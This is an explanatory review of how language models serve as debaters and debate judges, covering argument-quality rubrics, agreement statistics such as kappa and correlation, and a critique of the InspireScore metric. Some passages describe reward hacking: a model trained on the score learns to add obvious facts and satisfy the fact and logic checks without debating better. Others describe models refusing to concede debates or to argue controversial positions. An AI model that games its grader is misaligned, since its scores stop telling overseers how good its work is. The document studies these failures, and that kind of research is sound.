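# Language models as debaters and debate judges: how argument quality and persuasion are measured

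## Argument quality, persuasion and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write text. In a debate, it can act as a debate opponent, which argues an assigned side against a person or another model, or as an LLM judge, which reads the arguments and scores them or names the winner. Measures of argument quality are needed to tell whether one debate opponent argues better than another. An LLM judge's scores must also be compared with people's before there are grounds to trust it.

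A debate starts from a motion, a statement that one side defends and the other attacks. If the motion is "Cities should ban private cars from their centres", the side in favour might argue that exhaust fumes make people on busy streets ill, so fewer cars would mean fewer sick residents. The side against might answer with a rebuttal, a reply aimed at that argument, saying that electric cars have no exhaust, so a city could ban only petrol and diesel cars. An LLM debate opponent could write either speech. An LLM judge would receive both, usually with a rubric that lists dimensions (qualities to score separately, such as clarity or logical validity) and explains how to score each one. The judge might give the rebuttal the higher mark for logic because the first speaker never explained why the ban must cover electric cars.

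Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *InspireDebate* that Project Debater, an earlier automated debater, depended on curated knowledge bases and fixed rules. Current models need far less scaffolding. In *Must Read*, a survey of more than 150 works on computational persuasion, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) add another role for a model, that of persuadee, the party whose mind the arguer is trying to change.

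### Quality, judged persuasiveness and attitude change

Calling an argument "good" or "persuasive" can mean three things. Argument quality is how well an argument meets stated standards, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Judged persuasiveness is how convincing a rater or judge thinks the argument is. Attitude change is the difference between a person's stated agreement with a claim before and after hearing the argument. For example, someone who rates their agreement with the car ban at 40 out of 100 before and 55 after has an attitude change of +15.

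An argument's quality, its judged persuasiveness and the attitude change it produces can each be high when another is low. Bozdag and colleagues reproduce a sample anti-smoking message that falsely claims a single puff can cause instant and permanent brain damage. It is a bad argument by any standard that requires true premises, but a smoker who believes it might still quit. A listener whose support for the car ban is already 100 out of 100 can find the exhaust argument extremely convincing, but their support can't rise any further.

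Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) directly compared logical standing with judged persuasiveness in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. They ran 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine language-model set-ups. To measure persuasiveness, they showed crowd workers excerpts from two debates and asked which speaker argued more persuasively, collecting 9,702 judgements. To measure logical standing, they used a formal theory of dialogue. Their platform labelled each sentence as a move, such as a claim, a concession or a retraction, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own.

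The models took the top nine of 22 places in the crowd's ranking for persuasiveness. The student who came first under the formal rules ranked 15th with the crowd. The crowd's favourite, a version of GPT-4o with several cooperating agents and a database, ranked 13th under the formal rules. The formal ranking has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. Each model decided whether it had conceded, so a model that refused to concede could rank higher without arguing any better. The researchers also ran no significance tests. The study is good evidence that the two rankings differ, but weaker evidence that the students reasoned better than the models.

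Attitude change is harder to measure, because only the person being persuaded can report it. Raters in *I understand your perspective (2026)*, a study of arguments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, had to say whether an argument could change somebody else's opinion, and the paper acknowledges that they could only speculate. Datasets also differ in whether they record attitude change. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength (2025)* contrasts a collection of 5,300 short arguments, each with a score pooled from many raters, with forum data that record whether a particular person changed their mind in a discussion. The terms are also used loosely. In *STATe-of-Thoughts (2026)*, "persuasiveness" means the effect on a reader and "argument quality" means people's preference for a text, although a preference is an opinion about the text and so is closer to judged persuasiveness as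 defined above.

Attitude change can also, in principle, be negative, if an argument pushes people further from the claim. Guess and Coppock (2018) looked for this in three large survey experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and found no evidence of it, even under conditions that should have favoured it.

### The theory behind most rubrics

Argumentation theorists have long used "strong argument" to mean either one that wins an audience over or one that ought to. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys the theories from Aristotle onwards and sorts their standards into three main dimensions, each with several parts. Cogency, the logical dimension, means that the argument has acceptable premises that are relevant to its conclusion and sufficient to draw it. Effectiveness, the rhetorical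 dimension, means that the argument persuades its target audience or strengthens their existing agreement. Reasonableness, the dialectical dimension, concerns the exchange between the parties and means that the argument helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept.

| Main dimension | Part | What a rater checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | The premises deserve belief |
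| | Local relevance | The premises bear on the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | Together, the premises support the conclusion well enough |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | The writer comes across as worth believing |
| | Emotional appeal | The feelings it stirs make the audience more open to the argument |
| | Clarity | The language is correct and unambiguous, without digression |
| | Appropriateness | The style suits the issue |
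| | Arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts the arguments and the manner of putting them |
| | Global relevance | The argument helps to settle the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | The argument answers the objections one could expect |

Adding the three main dimensions and a mark for overall quality gives 15 scores per argument. The exhaust argument would score well on local relevance, because illness is a reason to act on fumes, but badly on global sufficiency, because the speaker ignored the electric-car objection, which is easy to foresee.

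In the theories that Wachsmuth and colleagues drew on, effectiveness and reasonableness both benefit from cogency, and reasonableness also depends on effectiveness. Their scheme defines effectiveness by an argument's effect on an audience, but the raters who score it have to imagine that audience. The scores therefore measure judged persuasiveness, which the scheme counts as part of argument quality.

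Giving each argument 15 scores is a lot of work for a rater. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) ran 14 pilot experiments with four linguistically trained annotators to find a simpler procedure. They kept the scores for the three main dimensions and overall quality, and replaced each of the other 11 with an optional yes-or-no question, such as whether the author rebuts counterarguments adequately, to guide the four remaining scores. They also widened the scale from three points to five because the annotators found the steps on the shorter scale too large. With this procedure they built a corpus of 5,285 English arguments from debate forums, Yahoo question-and-answer pages and Yelp restaurant reviews. The reviews seldom state a claim, so they treated the star rating as the claim and the text as the argument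 for it.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment (2025)* describes the three-part division as the most commonly adopted taxonomy in the field, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models (2026)* uses it to have models compare arguments in pairs. Wang and colleagues' six-dimension debate rubric also builds on it.

### Why counting shared words fails

Before researchers could ask a model to apply a rubric, the cheap way to score machine-written text was to compare it with a reference text written by a person. Text-overlap metrics count the words or word sequences that the two have in common. ROUGE, a family of metrics designed for summaries, includes the simple ratio

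ROUGE-1 recall = shared words / words in the reference

BLEU, designed for translation, looks at sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the new text that also occur in the reference, and BP penalizes texts shorter than the reference (it equals 1 for longer ones).

Suppose the reference is "Cities should ban cars because exhaust fumes make residents ill" and a model writes "Cities should not ban cars because exhaust fumes make residents ill". All ten reference words appear in the model's sentence, so ROUGE-1 recall is 1.0, the maximum. BLEU combines the shares of the model's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference. These are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 5/8, which give a score of 0.74, very high for a translation. Yet the model's sentence defends the other side, and its reason no longer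 supports its claim.

Suppose a model writes "Asthma rates climb near busy roads, so town centres should close to private vehicles". This is a decent argument for the right side, and its premise is more specific than the reference's, but the only word the two share is "should". Its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.1, and its BLEU score is zero because no two-word sequence matches.

Good arguments on the same question can differ more than good translations of the same text, because a translation has to keep the meaning of its source and an argument has no comparable constraint. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, examined 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates and found that 65.3% of the writers' main arguments were unique within their debate. If any one essay were used as the reference, most of the others would count as failures. Adding more references would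 help with the second toy sentence, but it wouldn't solve the problem with the word "not".

### Correlation and kappa

An LLM judge might be able to stand in for a human rater even if word counts cannot. To test this, researchers have people and the judge score the same items, then calculate how well the two sets of scores agree. They can measure agreement in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

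Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With human scores x and judge scores y, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Rank correlation uses only the order of the items. Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, with tied items sharing an average rank. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of items and counts the concordant pairs C, which both scorers put in the same order, and the discordant pairs D, which they put in opposite orders. For n items without ties,

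τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kappa measures agreement on the labels themselves, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If pₒ is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and pₑ is the share on which they would match by luck, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose people rate five speeches 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and an LLM judge gives them 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Every judge score is one point below the human score, so the points lie on a straight line and r is 1. The order is the same, including the tie, so Spearman's rho is also 1. Nine of the ten pairs of speeches are concordant and one is tied, so the version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties is 1 as well. But the judge's score doesn't match the human score for any speech, so pₒ is 0. Chance would produce a match on one speech in five, so pₑ is 0.2 and kappa is (0 − 0.2)/(1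 − 0.2) = −0.25, which is worse than chance. A weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, is 0.68 with the usual squared weights.

The right measure of agreement depends on how the scores will be used. This judge picks the same best speech as people do. But if a teacher passes every speech that scores 4 or more, three speeches would pass on people's scores and only one on the judge's.

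Pearson and rank correlation can also differ. If the judge uses a ten-point scale and gives the first speech 10 but leaves its other scores unchanged, the order stays the same and Spearman's rho stays at 1. Pearson's r drops to 0.84 because the one large gap makes the relationship less linear.

*Argumentation Quality Assessment*, a follow-up by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, compared argument quality with judged persuasiveness. It took 736 pairs of debate-forum arguments for which crowd workers had picked the more convincing one, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely these choices matched the ratings of three experts. Tau was 0.64 for overall quality, the highest of the 15 dimensions, and 0.38 for emotional appeal. Without ties, 0.64 would mean that the experts and the crowd ordered 82% of pairs the same way. So for short posts written by people, quality and judged persuasiveness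 largely agree, which makes the split that Robinson and colleagues found between crowd opinion and formal debate results seem less likely to hold generally.

In the essay study by Kim and colleagues, one researcher and an LLM judge sorted 20 essays into five stances, from strongly against to strongly in favour. They agreed on 70% of the essays, and kappa was 0.625, which implies a chance agreement of 20%. In a separate check, two of the researchers labelled how far pairs of arguments overlapped. Their kappa was 0.61 with four labels, but rose to 0.80 when the same judgements were merged into two, because much of their disagreement had been between neighbouring labels. Kappas from a five-point scale and a yes-or-no question are therefore not directly comparable.

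A correlation between listeners' ratings and their attitude change can also mislead, because it doesn't show that higher-rated speeches change attitudes more. Suppose three people hear speech A and three others hear speech B. Each rates the speech's persuasiveness, then shifts some number of points towards its claim. The pairs of rating and shift are (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7) for speech A, and (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6) for speech B. Across all six listeners the correlation is 0.83, so people who rated their speech more highly also tended to move further. Yet speech B has the higher average rating, 5 against 4, and the smaller average shift, 4 against 5, so choosing the higher-rated speech would mean choosing the less persuasive one. To show that ratings identify the speech that changes attitudes more, a study has to compare average ratings and average shifts across many speeches.

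### When the human raters disagree

All these comparisons treat human scores as the standard, but human raters of arguments disagree a great deal, which limits what agreement with them can show. For example, if three people split two to one on whether a speech is convincing, even the best judge can agree with at most two of them.

A standard way to work out the limit for numerical scores is to assume that each rater's score is the true quality of the speech plus a personal error unrelated to anyone else's. If two raters correlate at ρ, a judge whose scores matched the true quality exactly would correlate with either of them at √ρ. A correlation of 0.6 with a single rater could therefore be a perfect result if ρ = 0.36, but would be a poor one if ρ = 0.81, where the limit is 0.9. Averaging over raters raises the limit because personal errors partly cancel. The average of k raters has reliability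 kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), and the limit is the square root of that, which is 0.92 for ten raters with ρ = 0.36.

Studies of argument quality usually report Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles more than two raters and can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. When three experts scored 304 arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, alpha for the pair that agreed most ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three experts gave the same score on 87.5% to 98% of arguments, depending on the dimension, but on a three-point scale, at least two of three people choosing at random would match 78% of the time.

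Global sufficiency shows most clearly why agreement should be corrected for chance. All three experts gave identical scores on 44.7% of arguments, more than on any other dimension, but alpha was only 0.27. Few of the arguments rebutted an objection, and at least two experts gave the lowest score to 231 of the 304. When one score is that common, experts will often match by chance.

Crowd workers can partly replace experts. In a follow-up, Wachsmuth and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate each of the same arguments, then split the ratings into two groups of five. For cogency, one group's average agreed with the experts at an alpha of 0.38 and the other's at 0.05. With only five ratings per argument, a researcher could have reported either number.

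With the simpler procedure of Ng and colleagues, crowd agreement with the original experts on overall quality rose from 0.43 to 0.55 on 200 arguments from the earlier debate corpus. On their own debate-forum texts, however, agreement between crowd and experts was only 0.19, compared with 0.53 on the question-and-answer pages. They attribute the lower agreement on the forum texts than on the earlier corpus to the greater complexity of the new texts. Agreement can also be low when people answer a single simple question. In a study they cite, which asked people which arguments they would recommend to a friend for a speech, the average kappa was 0.12.

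Pooling many judgements can give a stable ranking even when individual judges often disagree. In the study by Robinson and colleagues, crowd workers agreed little on individual comparisons (alpha of 0.188), but left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning workers each ranked the 22 debaters almost identically to the whole crowd (alphas of 0.92 or more). The rankings match partly because each group's answers also counted towards the overall ranking. Even so, the result is consistent with averaging reducing the noise in individual judgements.

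Annotators often disagree because they read an argument differently or apply different standards, but averaging their scores treats the disagreement as error. One forum post in Ng and colleagues' corpus defends state censorship, arguing that without it people might challenge "Our Leader", and adds that obedience would make the firing squads unnecessary. Three trained annotators scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2. The annotator who gave it 1 took it at face value and found it weak, while the one who gave it 5 read it as sharp irony. Such cases were common enough that *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) reports strong disagreement among its experts about effectiveness. An LLM judge that returned the average score, 2.7, would be counted as matching the human raters perfectly, but its score would reflect neither reading of the post.

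## InspireScore: scoring a debate on six dimensions

Wang and colleagues designed InspireScore to rest partly on something other than opinion, which would be valuable because human raters disagree so much about arguments. An LLM judge reads the debate and scores four of the six dimensions, much as a human rater would. The other two are the share of a speaker's facts that hold up in a web search and the share of the speaker's conclusions that follow from the premises.

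### The dimensions and their formulas

| Dimension | What it measures | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | Whether the argument wins approval or stirs feeling in the audience or judges | LLM judge, 0 to 1 |
| Clarity | Whether it is clear, concise and easy to understand | LLM judge, 0 to 1 |
| Arrangement | Whether the order and structure help to present the case | LLM judge, 0 to 1 |
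| Relevance | Whether it addresses the motion | LLM judge, 0 to 1 |
| Factual authenticity | How many of the stated facts are true | Web fact check |
| Logical validity | Whether the reasoning supports the conclusions | Translation into logic |

Wang and colleagues call the first four dimensions subjective and the last two objective. A single prompt covers all four subjective dimensions and describes the two ends of each scale. For a subjective dimension D, a side's score is the mean of its scores s over the m rounds of the debate:

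S_D = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m) / m

For factual authenticity, let fᵢ be the number of facts in round i that the check finds true and nᵢ the number of facts it extracts:

S_FA = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Logical validity has the same form, with cᵢ for the conclusions in round i that follow from the premises and Nᵢ for all the conclusions in that round:

S_LV = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_m)

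The two objective formulas pool the rounds before dividing, so a round with more facts counts for more. A speaker with 2 true facts out of 2 in one round and 4 out of 8 in the next scores 6/10, or 0.6, whereas averaging the two rounds' shares would give 0.75. The total InspireScore is the unweighted mean of the six dimensions.

### The web fact check

The fact check uses three prompts. The first has a language model split the speech into "atomic facts", standalone statements that each contain one idea. From the exhaust argument for a car ban, the model might extract "Exhaust fumes make people on busy streets ill" and "Fewer cars would mean fewer sick residents". The second statement is a prediction, which a search can support only indirectly, but the prompt makes no exception for predictions or value judgements.

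The second prompt turns the list of facts into search queries. The third gives the model the search results and instructs it to label each fact true, false or unknown. Only true facts count towards the score, so a fact that the results neither confirm nor refute has the same effect as a false one. If the search returns nothing, the prompt instructs the model to rely on its training instead, so the facts aren't checked against the web.

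### The translation into logic

For logical validity, a language model first rewrites the speech in first-order logic, a formal language in which JunkFood(x) can stand for "x is junk food" and an arrow for "if … then". The model then applies rules of inference, such as concluding B from A and "if A then B", and labels each conclusion true, false or unknown. Only conclusions labeled true count. No separate program checks the proof.

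Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a speech on whether schools should ban junk food. The speaker gives three reasons: junk food makes students ill, schools are responsible for students' well-being, and a ban would help. The translation has these premises:

1. JunkFood(x) → CausesHealthIssues(x)
2. CausesHealthIssues(x) → ShouldBan(x)
3. SchoolResponsibility(PromoteHealth)

It also has two conclusions. One is that junk food that causes health issues should be banned. The other is that if schools are responsible for promoting health, junk food should be banned. The model marks both as true, so the speech scores 2/2.

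The translator added premise 2, which the speaker never stated, and the first conclusion follows only because of it. The premise would also justify banning school rugby. The worked example derives the second conclusion from premise 3, but nothing in premise 3 connects a school's duty to a ban. The second conclusion holds only if premises 1 and 2 already establish that junk food should be banned, in which case the duty adds nothing. The formal version also omits the speaker's claim that a ban would help.

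### Agreement with human scores

To compare InspireScore with human ratings, Wang and colleagues had a small open model, LLaMA-8B, argue both sides of 100 motions. Three raters with master's degrees and debating experience scored each of the 200 sides from 1 to 10 on the six dimensions. If their scores on a dimension differed by about two points or more, they had to score that debate again. This rule makes the average score steadier, but it also removes the disagreement needed to estimate the highest possible correlation with these raters.

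InspireScore's Pearson correlation with the average human score was 0.643, compared with 0.394 for Debatrix, an earlier automatic debate judge, and 0.112 for plain GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues report a 44% improvement over Debatrix, which is the average of the relative gains in Pearson correlation (63%), Spearman's rho (41%) and Kendall's tau (28%).

The comparison with Debatrix isn't quite like for like, because Debatrix ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an older model, and Wang and colleagues don't name the model behind InspireScore. They also don't test the four subjective dimensions without the two objective ones. That test would have been useful because each subjective dimension alone had a higher Pearson correlation with the human scores than Debatrix as a whole.

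*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, the length of debates. Its LLM judge reads one speech at a time and writes an analysis, which it rereads alongside the next speech. It analyzes argument, sources and language separately, then combines the analyses into a verdict. On 22 transcribed competition debates between four teams, Debatrix named a winning team 51.5% of the time. GPT-4, reading each whole debate at once, did so 34.8% of the time and always chose one of the two teams that spoke last.

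Neither figure is high for this set of debates. Sixteen of the 22 had two winners, so picking a team at random would be right 43% of the time. Always picking the second team to speak would be right 73% of the time.

Liang and colleagues also collected 100 written debates between people from DebateArt, a website whose users vote on the winner. They coded a win for the side in favour as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the side against as 1, then calculated the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual results. They multiplied this by 100, and lower is better. Debatrix scored 42.21 and GPT-4 44.84. ChatGPT scored 49.99, worse than the 48.2 from calling every debate a tie. For the users' separate votes on argument, Debatrix's error of 47.5 was slightly worse than the 47.2 from calling every debate a tie.

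On the same 100 debates, InspireScore's RMSE was 35.36. If its predictions took the same three values, it named the losing side as winner in at most 12 debates. This result is better evidence for InspireScore than the correlation of 0.643, because people wrote these debates and voters outside the project decided the verdicts. But the baselines are again old, since they match the figures Liang and colleagues published for model versions from January 2024.

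### What the total hides

A high total can conceal a poor score on one dimension. Inspire-Phi-3.6B is a small model that Wang and colleagues trained with the help of InspireScore. Its four subjective scores average 0.827, its facts score 0.813 and its logic only 0.494:

(0.803 + 0.806 + 0.840 + 0.860 + 0.813 + 0.494) / 6 = 0.769

About half of this model's conclusions don't follow from its premises, by InspireScore's measure. The model still ranked fourth of ten, ahead of Inspire-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 0.720 for logic and 0.735 overall.

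Human raters gave Inspire-Phi nearly the same total as the automatic scoring did, 0.761, and nearly the same logic score, 0.512. Here too, the similar totals obscure a disagreement, this time about facts, which the human raters scored at 0.696 and the automatic check at 0.813. The automatic check ranked Inspire-Phi third of the ten models for facts, while the human raters ranked it seventh.

With six equal weights, style and presentation make up two thirds of the total. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used InspireScore to test a debate-writing system but averaged three categories (subjective, logic and facts) instead of six dimensions. With those weights, Inspire-Phi would fall to 0.711 and Inspire-Qwen would overtake it with 0.744. Totals from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though both are called InspireScore.

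*PolyDebate* (2026), which describes a debate trainer for students, uses weights from a university course, with 30% for analysis, 30% for persuasiveness, 25% for clarity and 15% for appropriateness. *The Confident Liar* (2026) scores debates between models by adding up three scores, but sets the total to zero if the judge finds a critical failure such as invented evidence or a major contradiction. This prevents good style from making up for a fabricated source, but the whole score may then depend on one yes-or-no judgement by a language model.

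### Why the objective scores agreed least with people

The LLM judge's scores correlated more strongly with human judgement on emotional appeal than on facts.

| InspireScore dimension | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 0.445 | 0.435 |
| Clarity | 0.442 | 0.379 |
| Relevance | 0.428 | 0.393 |
| Arrangement | 0.403 | 0.365 |
| Logical validity | 0.341 | 0.277 |
| Factual authenticity | 0.230 | 0.245 |
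| Total | 0.643 | 0.581 |

Wang and colleagues don't say which human score they compared each dimension with, and the meaning of these numbers depends on that choice. If they used the raters' score for the same dimension, 0.230 means that the fact check agreed only weakly with the raters' view of the facts. If they used the raters' overall score, the fact check could be accurate, and 0.230 could mean that true facts did little to raise the raters' opinion of a speech. Wang and colleagues interpret the low figures as a sign that the objective dimensions are fairly independent of the subjective ones, which makes more sense if they used the overall score.

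They also argue that the six dimensions must be distinct because none correlates above 0.5 with human judgement. This doesn't follow. If InspireScore counted clarity twice, using the same scores, both copies would correlate at 0.442 with the human scores despite being identical. Showing that the dimensions are distinct requires their correlations with each other, which the paper doesn't report.

A rough estimate is possible, though. Suppose that the comparison was with the overall human score and that the six dimensions vary by similar amounts. If r₁ to r₆ are their correlations with that score and ρ̄ is their average correlation with each other, then

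r_total = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆) / √(6 + 30ρ̄)

The six correlations add up to 2.289 and r_total is 0.643, so ρ̄ is about 0.22. This low value could mean that the dimensions overlap little, or that they are six poor measurements of one underlying quality, which would also correlate weakly with each other. Averaging would raise the correlation in either case, just as averaging several raters does, so the rise from about 0.4 to 0.643 fits both explanations.

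Wang and colleagues had ten models debate each other, with 1,800 debates per model, and published each model's average scores from InspireScore and from human raters. Across the ten models, the automatic and human averages correlate at 0.89 for facts, 0.94 for logic and 0.95 for emotional appeal. The total scores correlate at 0.99, and the two rankings differ only in the order of two nearly tied models. Given the correlation for facts, the fact check must detect something that people also notice.

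Little of this shows in single debates, likely in part because individual scores are noisy. A speech may contain only a handful of facts, so one or two doubtful labels can change its score a lot, but such errors largely cancel out over many debates. A high correlation is also easier to reach across the ten models because they differ from each other far more than 200 speeches by one model do. InspireScore looks dependable for ranking models of very different ability, but much less so for showing a student which of two speeches had better facts.

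Some of the noise may come from the human raters. The instructions define factual authenticity as the proportion of facts "verified as true" but don't tell raters to look anything up. A rater who relied on memory would be scoring how plausible the facts sounded.

### Why subjective dimensions resist automatic scoring

Correlations of 0.40 to 0.45 are still low. One obstacle to higher ones is that emotional appeal depends partly on the listener. A speech for the car ban that dwells on a child with asthma may move a parent and annoy a plumber who needs a van to get to work. InspireScore prompts the LLM judge to assess whether the argument resonates with "the audience or judges" without describing them. The LLM judge therefore has to assume an audience, as the human raters did, and close agreement between them would show only that they assumed similar audiences.

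Differences between listeners can't be the whole explanation. Listeners should disagree much less about whether a speech addresses the motion than about whether it is moving, yet relevance did no better than emotional appeal.

In spoken debate, a transcript also leaves out much of what an audience reacts to. *PolyDebate* uses sound recordings to judge pronunciation and fluency, video to judge non-verbal delivery, and both to judge audience appeal. A judge that sees only the words has to infer these things from cues such as sentence length or a rhetorical question. This limitation would matter for any attempt to score a live debate with the prompts from the study by Wang and colleagues, but it can't explain the low correlations in that study, because its debates existed only as text.

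People may not draw distinctions fine enough for a model to match. Users of DebateArt can vote separately on arguments, sources and language. In the 100 debates that Liang and colleagues collected, the vote was tied on language in 66, on sources in 67 and on arguments in 11. To account for this, Liang and colleagues counted any gap of up to three points on Debatrix's ten-point scale as a tie for sources and language.

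### Why the objective dimensions are less objective than they look

The factual score is a proportion, so a speaker can raise it by adding facts that nobody disputes. Suppose a speech for the car ban makes four factual claims and two are true, for a score of 0.5. If the speaker adds six remarks like "Cars have engines", the score rises to 0.8, though the case is no stronger. *Core* (2024) raises this concern about scores of this type in general, and also notes that a model could repeat whatever is most likely to be true. InspireScore's extraction prompt specifies that facts should not overlap, which guards against repetition but still allows obvious facts.

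Equal weights also make an error in the central claim look minor. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took a language model's answers to 6,733 queries and had a model falsify the most important piece of information in each. In one answer, the model changed Geronimo from a leader of the Apache to a leader of the Sioux. For questions with a single correct answer, the average share of supported facts fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. A debater whose whole case rests on one false statistic could likewise lose only a small part of their score.

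Even the number of facts counted in a speech depends partly on how the model splits it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) notes that the same text can receive different scores depending on how finely a method splits it. Splitting can also remove context. For example, "traffic fell by a fifth" may be true of one street in August but false of the city. *TriQua* (2026) therefore attaches qualifiers to complex facts instead of breaking everything into the smallest possible statements.

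A speech can also mislead without making a false statement. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests this with texts whose statements are all true but ordered to suggest a false story, for example by reversing cause and effect. Methods that check one fact at a time and strong language models that read the whole text all scored below 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

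Logical validity has a similar limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead if readers infer more than the premises support. Formal checks do better on narrow questions. The survey describes a system that tests financial claims against companies' filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Few claims in a debate about junk food or cars are as easy to check.

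The larger difficulty in judging logical validity is that people rarely state all their premises. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of someone who says that the forecast predicts rain (r), so you should take an umbrella (u). The argument is valid only with the added premise r → u, "if the forecast predicts rain, take an umbrella". Feng and Hunter prompt a language model to supply the missing steps. For their tests, the same prompt also asks for a second chain of reasoning from the same premise that fails to support the claim or contradicts it. Because the model can fill the gap either way, it has a lot of influence over whether an argument counts as valid.

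Gaps like this are common. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers, language models and other sources, and found that on average 41% of an argument's premises were implicit. They note that any argument can be made formally valid by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Every speech would therefore get full marks for logic if the translator were willing to add such premises, while most ordinary arguments would fail if it added none.

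How often a reconstruction is valid also depends on the model that writes it. When Ryu and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to reconstruct arguments, 51.7% of the results were valid with reasoning off and 80.8% with reasoning at the highest setting. An earlier reconstruction system always produced valid results, but it lost 79% of comparisons with Ryu and colleagues' own system on faithfulness to the original. In InspireScore, a higher logic score could likewise come from a better argument or from a less faithful translation.

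According to *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), speakers leave out some premises because they seem too obvious to mention, and others to avoid scrutiny. Filling in an obvious premise is fair to the speaker, but filling in a doubtful one, such as the rule that anything unhealthy should be banned, rewards the speaker for hiding it.

### Training a model on the score that grades it

Wang and colleagues also used InspireScore to train debaters, in a procedure they call InspireDebate. A small model first learns from example arguments that GPT-4o wrote for 100 motions. It then debates another 510 motions, and InspireScore picks out better and worse responses for a second stage of training. The procedure also lets the model search the web while it debates.

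The second stage uses direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred texts more likely and rejected ones less likely. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the training minimizes

L = −log σ( log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)] )

π is the probability the model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

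Wang and colleagues then used InspireScore to grade the finished models on 100 motions they had set aside, so the models couldn't have memorized good answers. But a model that has learned to exploit the score's mistakes can still do so on new motions, because the same mistakes apply to every motion. For example, if the fact check rewards safe, obvious facts, a model trained on it may produce more of them and earn a higher grade without debating any better.

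Most of the improvement, however, came from the GPT-4o examples and web search. Together they raised LLaMA-8B's InspireScore from 0.393 to 0.649, and training on the score added only 0.083, for a final 0.732. Part of the first gain may have little to do with debating skill. The untrained model often refused to argue for controversial positions, and the examples taught it to argue for them. They also taught it to set out its reasoning and its argument separately, which is the format the logic check takes as input.

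Human raters scored all ten models as a check. Averaged over the four models that went through the procedure, the human total rose by 0.278, exactly as much as the automatic one. This is good evidence that the models improved, but the totals again hide differences between the dimensions. The human scores rose less than InspireScore's on facts (0.129 against 0.183) and logic (0.139 against 0.196), and slightly more on the subjective dimensions. With only four models, these differences could be chance, but they are what one would expect if the models had learned to satisfy the fact and logic checks somewhat faster than they learned to be accurate and logical. The human raters compared only the finished models with the untrained ones, so their scores can't show whether the last 0.083 was a real improvement.

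Wang and colleagues also tried using one dimension at a time to choose the preferred responses. The table below compares the resulting models with the one that had the GPT-4o examples and web search but no preference training.

| Basis for preferred responses | Subjective average | Objective average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.652 | 0.643 | 0.649 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.670 | 0.650 | 0.663 |
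| Clarity | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.630 |
| Relevance | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.587 |
| Factual authenticity | 0.563 | 0.615 | 0.580 |
| Arrangement | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.562 |
| Logical validity | 0.485 | 0.655 | 0.542 |
| All six dimensions | 0.746 | 0.704 | 0.732 |

Emotional appeal was the best single dimension for choosing preferred responses, and the only one that beat no preference training. This conflicts with the paper's commentary, which groups the objective dimensions with the most effective rewards. Choosing responses for their facts lowered even the objective average, from 0.643 to 0.615. The paper doesn't report facts and logic separately, so facts may have improved while logic fell. Still, the result supports the suspicion that the fact score is too noisy to show reliably which of two responses has the better facts.

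### Twenty debaters score the same dimensions

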